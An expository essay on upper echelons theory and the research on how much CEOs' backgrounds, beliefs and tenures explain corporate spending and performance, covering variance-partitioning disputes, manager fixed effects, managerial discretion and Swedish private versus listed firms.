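# Executives' beliefs and corporate investment: the management research and its bearing on AI safety spending

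## What upper echelons theory claims

In management research, upper echelons theory is the claim that a company's choices partly reflect the experiences, values and personalities of its top executives. The practical question is whether two similar companies will spend their money differently if their leaders have different beliefs. Researchers in management and finance have worked on that question since the 1980s, mostly by studying large companies and their chief executive officers (CEOs).

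Hambrick and Mason (1984) named the theory and first stated it in full in *Upper Echelons*. They claimed that managers' backgrounds "partially" predict a company's strategic choices and performance. Most writers on strategy at the time instead explained a company's actions by its market, competitors and costs, and said little about the people in charge.

### From a situation to a budget

The argument starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have too little knowledge and computing capacity to work out the best option in a complicated situation. The head of a large company faces far more information than anyone can take in, and which information they notice depends on their "cognitive base" and their values. Hambrick and Mason used "cognitive base" to mean an executive's knowledge and assumptions about future events, the available options and their consequences.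 They defined values as principles for ranking those options and consequences.

*Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026) describes the filtering as three steps. Executives first direct their attention to only part of what is going on (a limited field of vision). They then notice only some of what is in that part (selective perception). Finally, they give a meaning to what they noticed (interpretation) and base their choices on that meaning.

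Suppose two chemical companies are the same size, make the same products and have equally old plants. Each has $50 million uncommitted in next year's capital budget, which it can spend on expanding a profitable production line or replacing ageing pressure vessels. One company's CEO ran plants for twenty years, while the other's rose through the finance department.

The two CEOs differ first in their field of vision. The former plant manager still telephones the plants and hears about corrosion, while the finance-trained CEO spends the week with banks and investors and never sees the corrosion readings, which stop at the head of operations. If the readings reached both of them on one page of a very long budget file, the former plant manager would stop at that page and the other would go straight to the table of expected returns. Even if both read the page with care, they would interpret it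 differently. The former plant manager would take the thinning metal as an early sign of a rupture, while the other would note that the vessels are within the legal limit and conclude that replacement can wait. They would set different budgets from the same facts, without either being careless or dishonest.

Executives' values matter when they rank their options. The former plant manager might expect a rupture and still choose the new production line, if growth matters more to that person than the harm a rupture would do. Even after the CEO decides, the investment may not happen, since a board or a lender may refuse the money. Researchers call an executive's freedom to act managerial discretion, and the theory predicts much less about what a company will do when its executives have little of it.

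Hambrick and Mason expected the whole top team to be a better predictor than the CEO alone, because CEOs share power with their colleagues. In the example, the finance director and the head of operations have their own filters. Hambrick later qualified this, arguing that in many companies the senior managers hardly work as a team and each deal separately with the CEO. In such companies it makes more sense to study whoever is in charge of the decision at hand.

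### Why researchers counted years and degrees

Taken literally, the theory can only be tested by measuring what executives believe. Early studies mostly used age, years in the company, education and career history instead. Hambrick and Mason had recommended this, accepting that it would miss some important psychology. They argued that if the observable characteristics turned out to matter, later researchers could look for the underlying thinking.

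The choice was practical, because anyone can look up a CEO's age or degree in a directory, for hundreds of companies and many years back, and another researcher can check the result. Beliefs are much harder to collect. *How Influential is Experience?* (Stimpert and Duhaime, 2008) reports on a questionnaire mailed to the CEOs of 915 large American companies in 1991. After two follow-up mailings, there were 174 usable replies, just under 20 percent, which Stimpert and Duhaime considered a good rate for a survey of this kind.

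The original propositions could also be stated in terms of executives' backgrounds. Younger executives were expected to take more risks. Executives from marketing or research were expected to favour new products, while those from production or accounting were expected to favour efficiency. In an early test, *An empirical test of upper-echelon theory*, Norburn and Birley (1986) used the characteristics of 953 top managers at the 150 largest companies in five American industries, including dairy, footwear and tyres. The results generally supported the theory, although the outcome measured was financial performance, not spending.

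The theory's weak point is its assumption that managers' backgrounds indicate their beliefs. Lívia Markóczy, a management researcher who initially accepted this assumption, mapped the causal beliefs of individual managers at five Hungarian companies that Western companies had recently bought. Markóczy (1997), in *Measuring beliefs*, reported that among 91 managers some of the most-cited characteristics were related to beliefs, but not in a way that would justify using them as a substitute for beliefs. In a later essay, *From demography to cognitive measurements*, Markóczy calls the relationship "extremely weak". Managers' beliefs were much more strongly related to whether they worked in the department that the restructuring favoured than to their nationality or other personal characteristics.

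Stimpert and Duhaime found a similar result with their 174 CEOs. On a questionnaire, each CEO rated how appropriate 24 policies were for running a company with several lines of business. The answers fell into three patterns: a preference for closely related businesses, for strong brands and new products, or for strict financial targets. Neither a career in finance, accounting or law nor one spent at headquarters predicted which pattern a CEO held. Both career measures were crude yes-or-no codes, so they could have missed a subtler link. But if a finance career shaped CEOs' beliefs as much as people commonly assume, even crude data should have shown it.

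*Determinants of executive beliefs* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and colleagues, 1999) found that social influence among executives explained their beliefs better than experience in a particular department did. An earlier step in the theory, selective perception among executives, is also in doubt. In 1984 the standard evidence for it was a 1958 study by Dearborn and Simon, but later attempts to replicate that study found little support, according to the working paper *Managerial Discretion*, which reviews this literature.

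Beliefs may still matter for spending. In a companion paper on the same CEOs, *Managerial Cognition and Strategic Decision Making in Diversified Firms* (2008), Stimpert and Duhaime compared the three belief patterns with what the companies did. CEOs who favoured brands and new products ran companies that spent a larger share of sales on research and development and launched more products. CEOs who favoured strict financial targets did not spend less on research, contrary to a well-known complaint about American management in the 1980s.

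This is suggestive, but there are at least three problems with reading it as cause and effect. The CEOs gave their answers in 1991, while the counts of new products run from 1987 to 1991, so many of the launches came before the survey. One item in the brands-and-products pattern was the view that businesses should emphasise research and development, and a CEO may have been describing existing policy. Finally, the analysis controlled for the CEO's tenure, the company's profitability and, for most outcomes, its size, but not its industry. The head of a drug company will tend to say that research matters, and drug companies spend heavily on research whoever runs them.

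Markóczy concedes that the background studies, for all their faults, do find connections between executives' characteristics and what companies do. To our knowledge, critics of those studies have not fully answered this point. Background may affect spending through something other than belief, such as skills or contacts. Causation may also sometimes run in the other direction, a possibility Markóczy raises.

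Hambrick (2007) updated his theory in *Upper echelons theory*, restating its central premise in terms of executives' "experiences, values, and personalities". The 1984 abstract had mentioned only background characteristics. He also reviewed later refinements to the theory, including the roles of discretion and job demands. Executives who are short of time and under pressure to perform rely more on habit and past experience, so their personal characteristics should show more clearly in their decisions. Hambrick acknowledged a gap in explaining how executives' backgrounds affect their decisions. For example, researchers knew that CEOs who stay a long time stop making adaptive changes, but they did not know why.

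### Beliefs, values, traits and experiences

"What the CEO is like" covers several different things, and studies that seem to be about the same question often measure different ones.

A belief is a view that could be true or false, such as that the old pressure vessels have a one in fifty chance of rupturing next year. A value is a ranking of what matters, such as that avoiding a death is worth more than meeting this year's profit target. Two CEOs can agree on the odds but disagree about how much to spend on safety because their values differ. They can also share the same values but disagree because one of them thinks a rupture is all but impossible. A personality trait is a stable tendency that shows in many situations, such as caution or a need for admiration. An experience is something that happened to the person. Living through an explosion may change a CEO's estimate of the odds, or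 how much the CEO cares, or neither.

The distinction matters for prediction because new evidence can, at least in principle, change a belief within a week, whereas a trait will not change that fast. A person's past experiences are fixed, which makes them easy to record, but the record doesn't directly show what the person concluded from them.

Bromiley and Rau (2016), in *Social, Behavioral, and Cognitive Influences on Upper Echelons During Strategy Process*, reviewed 149 articles from roughly a decade of research and sorted them along similar lines. They put age, tenure and career in one group, and personality, values and emotional disposition in another. They treated cognition separately, including how executives frame problems and perceive changes in their industry. Research on CEO personality had grown very quickly over the period, but much remained to be done on cognition, which includes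 beliefs.

Some of the most popular measures fit more than one category. Bromiley and Rau classify overconfidence as personality, but an overconfident CEO also believes that the company's prospects are better than they are. Political ideology is mostly about values, but it usually comes with beliefs about how markets and governments work. When a study finds that either has an effect, researchers cannot easily tell whether the cause is the executive's beliefs or their personality or values.

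### The case for inertia and imitation

When Hambrick and Mason wrote, two influential schools of thought left executives little room to matter.

Population ecologists, led by Michael Hannan and John Freeman, argued in 1977 that organisations are too inert for their leaders to change them much. Past investments, established routines and internal politics keep a company doing what it already does. When conditions change, an industry adapts mainly because some companies fail and different kinds of companies replace them. On this view, most of the chemical companies' budgets were settled long before either CEO arrived.

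Institutional theorists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike because they answer to the same regulators, copy companies that seem successful and hire people with the same professional training. If so, both chemical companies would replace their vessels at about the age that inspectors, insurers and the rest of the industry consider normal, and swapping their CEOs should hardly change either budget.

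The positions have since moved closer together. Abatecola and Cristofaro (2020), in *Hambrick and Mason's "Upper Echelons Theory"*, trace the theory's shift from an early emphasis on leaders' free choice towards the view that leaders and their environment shape each other. The remaining disagreement is about how much executives matter, and where.

Beliefs might have a large effect on spending and still produce few differences between companies, because executives in the same line of business tend to hold the same beliefs. The usual framing of leaders against environment tends to hide this. Stimpert and Duhaime mention that the heads of many diversified companies adopted parts of General Electric's management philosophy, such as the rule that every business unit must lead its market. If all of them follow the rule, a comparison among those companies will find no effect of believing in it,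 even though all of them might have acted otherwise if a different philosophy had been in fashion. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' finding about social influence makes this more than a theoretical concern.

### Terms used in the research

A panel study follows many companies over several years, so a researcher can compare the same company before and after a new CEO arrives. This controls for whatever stays constant about the company. Stimpert and Duhaime surveyed CEOs only once, so they could not make this comparison.

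A proxy is an observable trait used to represent something that cannot be observed directly, such as a career in finance used to represent a belief in financial targets. A proxy can fail because it is unrelated to what it is meant to represent, or because it also reflects something else. For example, a CEO's age may indicate attitude to risk, but it also indicates how close the CEO is to retirement.

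The share of variance explained measures how much of the spread in an outcome is associated with a given factor. Suppose four chemical companies spend 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent of their sales on maintenance. The average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 20. Suppose also that finance-trained CEOs run the two low spenders and former plant managers run the two high spenders. The pairs average 3 and 7, each company is one point from its own pair's average, and those squared distances add up to 4. The CEO's background therefore "explains" 16 of the original 20, or 80 percent.

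That 80 percent figure is not decisive, because with only four companies, assigning the two backgrounds at random would produce it one time in three. A characteristic can also explain variation statistically without causing it. Researchers can calculate the share explained by which manager is in charge without measuring any of the manager's characteristics. *An empirical assessment of empirical corporate finance* treats such results as a guide to where better proxies are needed, which seems the right way to read them.

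Boards choose CEOs who suit plans already made, which creates a selection problem. A board that has decided to renew its old plants may well hire a former plant manager to do it. Maintenance spending then rises after the new CEO arrives, and the CEO appears to have caused the rise. A panel study does not remove the problem, because the plan and the appointment come at the same time.

Researchers can partly separate a CEO's influence from the company's existing plans by studying exogenous turnover, which is a change of CEO caused by death, illness or ordinary retirement rather than by those plans. If spending shifts after a CEO dies suddenly, a planned shift cannot have caused the departure. But sudden deaths are rare, so samples tend to be small, and an expected retirement gives the board years to prepare. The board also still picks the successor, and may pick one to suit a change of direction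 it already wanted.

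## How much of a company's conduct is traced to its CEO

Researchers use the dates of each CEO's tenure and the company's results to estimate the CEO effect, the share of the variance in a company outcome that they statistically attribute to who the CEO is. The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of work in 1972. Most later studies are about profits, and fewer are about spending or other things that a company decides for itself.

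### Variance partitioning step by step

The researcher collects yearly results, such as return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the company owns), for many companies over 15 or 20 years. The first statistical model contains only the calendar year, which captures booms and recessions. The researcher then adds markers for each industry, then each company and finally each CEO, noting at each step how much more of the variance in results the model explains. The increase from adding the CEO markers is the CEO effect.

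Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, estimated how much of the variance in return on assets was explained by year, industry, company and CEO, using data on 1,399 American companies between 1993 and 2012. The year explained 2.5 percent. Adding industries brought the total to 11.8 percent, adding companies brought it to 37.6 percent, and adding CEOs brought it to 55.6 percent. The CEO effect was therefore 18 percent of the variance, and 44.4 percent was left unexplained.

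The order of entry matters a great deal. When Quigley and Graffin entered CEOs first, the CEO effect in the same data was 52.8 percent. Most CEOs run only one company, so knowing the CEO usually means knowing the company and industry too, and the variation they share is attributed to whichever is entered first. Entering CEOs last is the cautious choice. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists earlier estimates of the CEO effect on American companies' profits that range from 8.7 to 31.6 percent, mostly between 10 and 20.

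### The dispute about chance

Profits rise and fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the CEO, and a CEO who serves in good years will look effective. In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza tried to measure how much of the CEO effect arises this way. Fitza kept the real list of years, industries, companies and CEOs but replaced the profits with random numbers, so that no CEO in the artificial data had any influence. Which CEO was in charge still explained 13.3 percent of the variance on average, against 17.7 percent with the real profits. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5 percent of the variance was clearly distinguishable from chance as a CEO effect. Carrier Management (2015), a trade magazine for insurers, took the result to mean that chance could account for over 70 percent of the CEO effect in past studies.

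Quigley and Graffin replied that most of the 13.3 percent comes from the way Fitza measured explained variance. The ordinary measure, R-squared, never falls when a researcher adds a variable, even a useless one. Each extra marker fits, on average, about one observation's worth of noise. Their version of Fitza's test had 2,228 more CEOs than companies and 20,348 yearly observations, so random data should produce a CEO effect of about 11 percent, and they found 11.0 percent.

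The usual remedy is adjusted R-squared, which subtracts what useless variables would explain by chance. With that correction, the CEO effect was 13.0 percent in the real data and zero in the random data. Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which groups CEOs within companies and companies within industries, and estimates the variation at each level. It put the CEO effect at 21.8 percent in the real data and 0.1 percent in the random data.

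Quigley and Graffin conceded that they had not dealt with luck that lasts a CEO's whole tenure. A new CEO may benefit from a product that the previous one developed, or inherit lawsuits over old decisions, as Mary Barra did at General Motors. They thought such luck would probably cancel out over many CEOs, because it makes some look more distinctive than they are and others less.

Luck doesn't average out in a measure of variance. Suppose one CEO truly raises profits by 2 points and another lowers them by 2, so the average squared effect is 4. If luck adds or subtracts 1 point over each tenure, with equal chances, each CEO ends up either 3 points or 1 point from the norm. The average squared effect is then 5, the average of 9 and 1. Luck has raised the apparent CEO effect by a quarter, even though it helps and hurts equally often.

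Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter* that the better statistical methods do not solve the problem. The original test used random numbers that were independent of one another, but in reality good luck often lasts several years. Under assumptions about chance that Fitza considers more realistic, the CEO effect on performance is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method the researcher uses.

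Quigley and Graffin seem to be right that the 13.3 percent baseline was mostly an artefact, and Fitza seems to be right about lasting luck. How much of the remaining effect is luck depends on how long luck lasts, which is hard to observe separately from what the CEO does. A stricter test estimates the effect on some of the data and checks whether it helps predict the rest. *Contextualized CEO Effect*, a seminar abstract from the China Europe International Business School, describes recent evidence that the CEO effect is negligible in such tests. The study itself added written information about the CEO's biography and the company's situation, which allowed out-of-sample predictions to explain 3.54 percentage points more of the variance in performance.

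### The CEO in context method

Hambrick and Quigley thought the traditional estimates were too low because they use a company's average over the whole period as its baseline. That average includes the CEO's own years and those of later CEOs, so some of what the CEO achieved is credited to the company.

Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes*, explain this with the example of a company run by three CEOs in turn, each for the same length of time. The company scores 5 on some measure under the first CEO, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. Its average is 9, so the older method credits the second CEO with only 10 − 9 = 1, although the score doubled. Hambrick and Quigley's "CEO in context" method instead compares each CEO with the predecessor, and credits the second CEO with 10 − 5 = 5. By the same arithmetic, the third CEO's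 credit falls from 3 to 2.

The researcher replaces the company's marker with its average score in the two years before the CEO took over, plus some measure of its financial health at that time, and replaces the industry marker with the average of the industry's other companies in the same year. This raised Hambrick and Quigley's estimate of the CEO effect on profits to 38.5 percent. They also argue that it rates individual CEOs more sensibly. Under the older method, Louis Gerstner, who is widely credited with saving IBM, scores as a poor CEO.

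Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, repeated the analysis on 33,996 yearly observations, about seven times as many as in the original. The CEO effect was much smaller when they used adjusted R-squared, but it still accounted for about a third of the variance in profits. It tended to be smaller in larger companies and under longer-serving CEOs.

The larger estimates come partly from an assumption that gives CEOs more credit. Two years of history describe a company less completely than its own marker does, so some of the company's lasting traits may be counted in the CEO's share. The second CEO in the example should be credited with the full 5 only if the company would otherwise have stayed where it was.

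### Social responsibility ratings

Wernicke and colleagues applied the method to corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning what a company does to benefit others beyond what the law requires. They chose CSR because a company decides how much to do for its workers or the environment, whereas its profits also depend on luck. This makes their study more relevant to spending than the work on profits, although they measured CSR ratings rather than money spent.

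The study's main data came from KLD, an investment research firm whose analysts record each company's strengths and concerns every year. A company's score is its number of strengths minus its number of concerns. The sample covered 1,199 CEOs at 819 American companies between 1993 and 2015. The year explained 3.9 percent of the variance in scores, the industry 4.1 percent and the conditions each CEO inherited 33.8 percent. CEOs explained a further 29.8 percent, leaving 28.4 percent unexplained. In a second ratings database, Asset4, which covered 380 CEOs, they explained 30.3 percent. Such ratings have flaws, but the similar figures suggest that the result does not depend on one agency's way of scoring.

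The CEO effect also varied little by subject, from 26.4 percent for treatment of employees to 28.3 percent for community work. CEOs apparently make more difference to a company's good works than to the harm it does, since the CEO effect was 26.5 percent for the total of strengths and 21.2 percent for the total of concerns. Industry mattered much more for concerns than for strengths.

To address selection, Wernicke and colleagues repeated the calculation for 359 changes of CEO that followed a death, a health problem or an ordinary retirement. The CEO effect was 26.9 percent, only slightly lower than in the full sample. They counted a departure as an ordinary retirement if the CEO was between 63 and 71 and the company was more profitable than the median, but they did not investigate the reason for every retirement. Boards could have planned for many of these retirements, so some selection may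 remain.

Upper echelons theory predicts that CEOs should matter more where they have more managerial discretion, and the results fit. Wernicke and colleagues found a CEO effect of 32.7 percent in the 40 percent of industries that give executives the most freedom, and 27.0 percent in the 40 percent that give them the least. They made the same comparison by how much spare cash and other short-term assets the CEO inherited relative to the company's short-term debts, and found effects of 32.9 percent for companies with more and 27.0 percent for those with less. Both gaps are modest and reported without margins of error.

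The choice of method made a much larger difference. Wernicke and colleagues applied four alternative methods to the KLD ratings, with somewhat different samples because each method requires different data.

| Method | What counts as the CEO's contribution | CEO effect on CSR ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CEO in context | Departure from the conditions the CEO inherited | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | Variation between CEOs, estimated together with variation between companies and industries | 22.3% |
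| CEOs who changed companies, plus the other CEOs of those companies | Differences between CEOs of the same company, and similarities when a CEO moves | 15.3% |
| Traditional partitioning, CEOs entered last | Departure from the company's long-run average | 12.7% |
| Only CEOs who changed companies | What stays the same when a CEO moves to another company | 6.8% |

Wernicke and colleagues let readers choose which estimate to use. The 6.8 percent figure is low by design, because it omits anything a CEO did at only one of two companies, and it is based on just 48 CEOs. We would treat 30 percent as the upper end of a range.

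These percentages are shares of variance, not of the budget. Suppose maintenance spending at a group of chemical companies has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 2 percentage points of sales. If CEOs accounted for 30 percent of the variance, a CEO whose influence was one standard deviation above the norm would raise spending by about 1.1 points of sales, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If they accounted for 6.8 percent, the increase would be about half a point, which would still be a lot of money at a large company.

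### Managers who change employers

If a manager has a lasting influence on spending, that influence should also appear at the manager's next company. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for this pattern in data on some 600 large American companies from 1969 to 1999. They tracked about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two of these companies, for three years or more at each. Only 117 moved from one CEO post to another, and the rest included finance chiefs and heads of divisions.

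The statistical model has the form:

*company policy = year + company + changing business conditions + manager + unexplained remainder*

The manager term, or manager fixed effect, measures the part of a company's behaviour that follows a manager from one employer to another. The model cannot separate this term from the company term for a manager who never changes employers.

The year, the company and conditions such as cash flow explained 91 percent of the variance in capital spending. Adding CEOs raised adjusted R-squared by 3 percentage points, and adding the other managers brought the total gain to just over 5. The total gain was also 5 points for research and development, about 11 for the number of acquisitions, and 2 for how heavily the company borrowed.

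The estimated differences between managers were large, even though these gains look small. The ratio of capital spending to assets averaged about 0.30. When Bertrand and Schoar ranked managers by their effect on this ratio, the effects at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by 0.20.

Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether a manager's record in one job matched the record in the next. Managers whose first company had borrowed one percent more than the model predicted went on to companies that borrowed about half a percent more than predicted. They then ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier, when the manager should have had no effect there. The link almost disappeared, so the policy changes had come after the manager arrived.

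This counts against the idea that companies were already changing course before they hired the manager. But as Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge, a board could still have decided on a change and waited for the right person before starting. They say they are not estimating a causal effect, because nobody assigns executives to companies at random.

### When the CEO leaves for unrelated reasons

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied CEO departures unrelated to the company's plans. If CEOs have personal styles, replacing one should make policies shift more than usual, but after these departures they did not. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007 and found no significant abnormal change in asset growth, investment, borrowing or profitability.

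After other departures, such as dismissals, policies did change by abnormally large amounts, and the changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues read this as a sign that CEOs do differ and that boards pick one who will make the changes they want. Contrary to Bertrand and Schoar, they also found that styles do not carry over from one employer to the next.

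Wernicke and colleagues found a large CEO effect after exogenous turnover, while Fee and colleagues found none, even though Wernicke and colleagues used Fee and colleagues' records of departures up to 2006. This may be partly because a CEO's personal values influence social responsibility more than they influence borrowing or investment. The methods also differed. Fee and colleagues compared policy changes after a departure with the changes that occur without one. Wernicke and colleagues calculated how much scores differed between CEOs, without subtracting the drift that a company's score would show under a single CEO. Adjusted R-squared removes noise that is independent from year to year, but not slow drift. Fee and colleagues' comparison is the more demanding test for predicting how a new CEO would change spending.

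Investors behave as if CEOs matter. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that many CEO deaths cause large moves in the share price, some of them upwards. Those reactions predict later changes in operating performance, so they are not just shock at the news. This is good evidence that CEOs affect a company's value, but a CEO can run a company well or badly, or be paid too much, without changing the proportion of its money that goes to investment.

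### Scrambled careers

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to replicate *Managing with Style* two decades later, in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, and found generally weaker manager effects. They then randomly reassigned managers' periods of employment to companies where those managers had not worked. The randomised data gave results about as strong as the real data, even though the managers could not have influenced those companies. They concluded that the apparent explanatory power of manager fixed effects may be largely a statistical artefact, and that any real style may be too complex to show up in accounting figures.

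Carow (2024) reports in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables* that Fee and colleagues had seen something similar when they scrambled the CEOs in their data. They suspected this happened because companies change slowly. A company that borrows heavily this year will probably borrow heavily next year, so almost any run of consecutive years looks distinctive, whoever is in charge. When they simulated policies that changed slowly and at random, the standard tests still found significant manager effects.

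Carow then tested the scrambling test on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 companies over 15 years, in which every person had a real and lasting influence on the company. The effects of individuals were still statistically significant after scrambling in 8,774 of the datasets. A researcher who took this as proof of an artefact would have wrongly concluded in each of those cases that the original effects were not real.

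The test was least reliable where few people changed companies, because the estimates for people who never move can include lasting differences between companies. Carow simulated another 10,000 datasets with company differences but no personal influence. The standard test wrongly found significant personal effects in 2,489 of them, mostly where movement was rare, compared with only 24 of the datasets that were pure noise.

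The amount of variance the individuals explained was more informative. Scrambling reduced it in 9,064 of 10,000 datasets when personal influence was real and in 5,153 when there was none, which is about what chance would produce. Carow recommends comparing the drop in the real data with the drop in simulated data that has the same pattern of careers.

Carow's results weaken the case against manager fixed effects but do not restore Bertrand and Schoar's original finding. In Jarosiewicz and Ross's data, scrambling left the explained variance no lower, as one would expect if the effects were spurious. Carow's simulations also estimated effects for people who stayed at one company, whereas Bertrand and Schoar estimated them only for people who moved, so the rarity of moves may matter less in Bertrand and Schoar's study. The dispute over scrambling does not affect what Fee and colleagues found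 after exogenous departures.

### Why a CEO effect is not a belief effect

The CEO variable in these models records only who held the job and when. Suppose maintenance spending at a chemical company rises from 3 to 5 percent of sales under a new CEO who used to be a plant manager. The new CEO may have different beliefs or values from the predecessor, may be better at persuading lenders to pay for new vessels, or may have brought along a head of operations who insisted on them. The CEO effect would be the same in every case. Bertrand and Schoar left open whether their manager effects reflect preferences, skills or opinions.

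Hambrick and Quigley point out that a particular attribute of a CEO can matter only to the extent that CEOs matter. The CEO effect is therefore roughly a ceiling on the effect of beliefs that differ between CEOs and stay the same throughout their tenure. The ceiling doesn't cover a belief that every CEO in an industry shares, because such a belief can affect spending without adding to the variance. If a CEO changes their mind halfway through their tenure, much of the resulting change in spending would count as unexplained, because the marker captures only the average over the whole tenure.

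One CEO's characteristics can also offset each other. Wernicke and colleagues cite studies in which narcissistic CEOs ran companies with higher social responsibility scores and CEOs with hubris ran companies with lower scores. A CEO with both traits might appear to have no influence, even if each trait had a substantial effect.

To find out how much of the CEO effect is due to belief, researchers have to measure something about the CEO. Bertrand and Schoar compared managers' birth dates and degrees, and found that older generations of CEOs generally made more conservative decisions, while managers with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies. But age and education are background characteristics, and background was a poor guide to belief among the managers Markóczy studied.

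## Where CEOs have more freedom: discretion, private ownership and founders

The CEO effects in the variance studies are averages across companies whose CEOs have very different amounts of freedom. The head of a cash-rich software company can redirect much of the budget within a year, while the head of a regulated gas pipeline may decide little beyond the timing of repairs. A CEO's beliefs can affect only the spending that the CEO has the power to change, so any prediction of spending from beliefs depends on managerial discretion.

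### Where discretion comes from

Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein developed the concept of discretion in 1987 to reconcile upper echelons theory with the schools that saw leaders as nearly powerless. They thought each side was right about some companies. In their account, a CEO has discretion over an action if the CEO can think of it and the people with power over the company would tolerate it. They traced discretion to the environment, the organisation and the executive.

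The environment allows a CEO more discretion when demand is growing, products can differ, and few laws or powerful customers dictate what the company does. A maker of perfume ingredients, for example, can compete in more ways than a maker of bulk chlorine, which sells the same substance as its rivals. Within the organisation, large size, old habits and money already sunk in plants reduce discretion, while spare cash increases it. A strong board or a dominant owner can remove most of a CEO's discretion. An executive's imagination, tolerance of ambiguity and political skill increase it, so successive holders of the same post may have different amounts.

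When a measure of discretion includes the executive, discretion is hard to separate from belief. A CEO who is certain that the company's old pressure vessels are sound will never consider replacing them, and in that sense lacks the option. Most researchers avoid this problem by scoring discretion only for the industry or the country.

Hambrick and Abrahamson (1995), in *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries*, asked a panel of academics to rate how much freedom executives have in various industries. The academics agreed closely with one another, and a separate panel of security analysts agreed with them. The ratings also matched the statistical indicators that Hambrick and Finkelstein had proposed. This makes the scores reliable, although academics and analysts may share the same impressions of which industries are dynamic.

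The discretion scores line up with the CEO effect, at least roughly. Hambrick and Quigley applied their "CEO in context" method to three groups of industries and found that CEOs explained 28.3 percent of the variance in profits where discretion was low, 35.0 percent where it was medium and 42.4 percent where it was high. Traditional partitioning gave 17.9, 15.6 and 21.5 percent for the same groups, and a multilevel model gave 21.0, 16.2 and 30.3. Hambrick and Quigley argued that their method is trustworthy because its figures rise with discretion, as the theory predicts. If we accept that argument, we can't also count the rise as independent support for the theory. Better support is that the CEO effect is largest in high-discretion industries under all three methods.

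Executives' attention also varies more where they have more freedom. Abrahamson and Hambrick (1997), in *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries*, used software to analyse the letters to shareholders in annual reports from 14 industries. The more discretion an industry allowed, the more its companies differed in what they paid attention to. If executives' beliefs vary in the same way, the effects of those beliefs should be easier to detect in high-discretion industries. However, these letters are public relations documents, and companies that already do different things will write about different things.

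### Differences between countries

Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, compared 100 American, 100 German and 100 Japanese companies over 15 years. They expected national values, ownership and board structure to constrain German and Japanese CEOs more than American CEOs. The CEO effect on performance, for better or worse, was substantially greater in the American companies.

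*Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011) extended the comparison to 15 countries. CEOs had more discretion in countries with individualist values, tolerance of uncertainty and loosely enforced social norms. They also had more where many small shareholders owned the typical company, where the legal system descended from English common law, and where employers could hire and dismiss easily. Countries with more discretion had larger CEO effects. The United States ranked first for discretion and Sweden sixth.

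With only 15 countries, it is hard to tell which of these six conditions matters. The United States and Britain, for example, combine common law with individualism and scattered share ownership. Still, the finding on ownership suggests that concentrated owners restrain CEOs, whereas the best study of private companies appears to suggest the opposite.

### Private and listed companies in Sweden

Almost all research on the CEO effect uses listed companies, because private companies seldom have to publish their accounts. Sweden requires both private and listed companies to report certified figures to the government. For *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022) had the national statistics agency link these accounts to employment records that identify each company's CEO. Their data cover 1,501 private companies with 5,751 CEOs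 and 178 listed companies with 653 CEOs, from 1997 to 2013. They included only private companies with more than 250 employees, to avoid comparing small businesses with large listed companies.

They did not predict whether CEOs would have a larger effect in private or listed companies, because they saw good arguments on both sides. Private companies' CEOs often have much of their own wealth in the company, which encourages caution, and their companies find it harder to raise money. Private companies may also have a few powerful owners. A family that owns a whole company can easily stop a hired CEO's plan, while a shareholder with a tiny stake in a listed company can do little about it. Listed companies also tend to pay in shares and options, which rewards risk-taking.

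A private company's CEO does not have to meet quarterly profit forecasts or explain to stock analysts why an investment is slow to pay off. Private companies also face fewer rules on disclosure and on how their boards operate. In an earlier American survey, finance chiefs said the main reason for staying private was to keep control of decisions.

Quigley and colleagues estimated the CEO effect with a multilevel model. For return on assets, it was 23.8 percent in private companies and 16.6 percent in listed ones. When they matched 174 companies of each kind by industry, average profitability and total assets, the gap widened, with 27.6 percent in private companies and 16.4 percent in listed ones. The difference appeared on every performance measure they tried.

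| Measure of performance | Private, all | Listed, all | Private, matched | Listed, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 23.8% | 16.6% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) | 20.8% | 17.4% | 23.3% | 17.9% |
| Altman's Z-score (an index of bankruptcy risk) | 21.1% | 17.6% | 21.0% | 17.5% |
| Profit before interest and tax | 18.9% | 10.9% | 17.5% | 9.4% |

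CEOs account for more variation in performance at private companies in absolute terms, not only as a share of the total. The square root of the variance that Quigley and colleagues attribute to CEOs, a measure of a typical CEO's influence, is about 6.7 percentage points of return on assets in private companies and 5.0 points in listed ones. In a model that pooled both groups, 25 percent of private companies' CEOs were more than 4 points above or below what their circumstances predicted, compared with 15 percent of listed companies' CEOs.

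The gap between private and listed Swedish companies is about as large as the historical change that Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found among listed American companies, where the CEO effect rose from 13.8 percent in 1950–1969 to 22.9 percent in 1990–2009. But the Swedish gap shrinks to about 3 points among companies with above-median assets, where the CEO effect was 23.5 percent in private companies and 20.6 percent in listed ones.

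Luck may also account for some of the gap. Private companies' profits had more year-to-year variation that the model could not explain, with a variance of 83 squared percentage points compared with 47 in listed companies. If luck lasts for several years, as Fitza argued, more volatile profits will make the CEO effect look larger even if the CEOs have no more influence.

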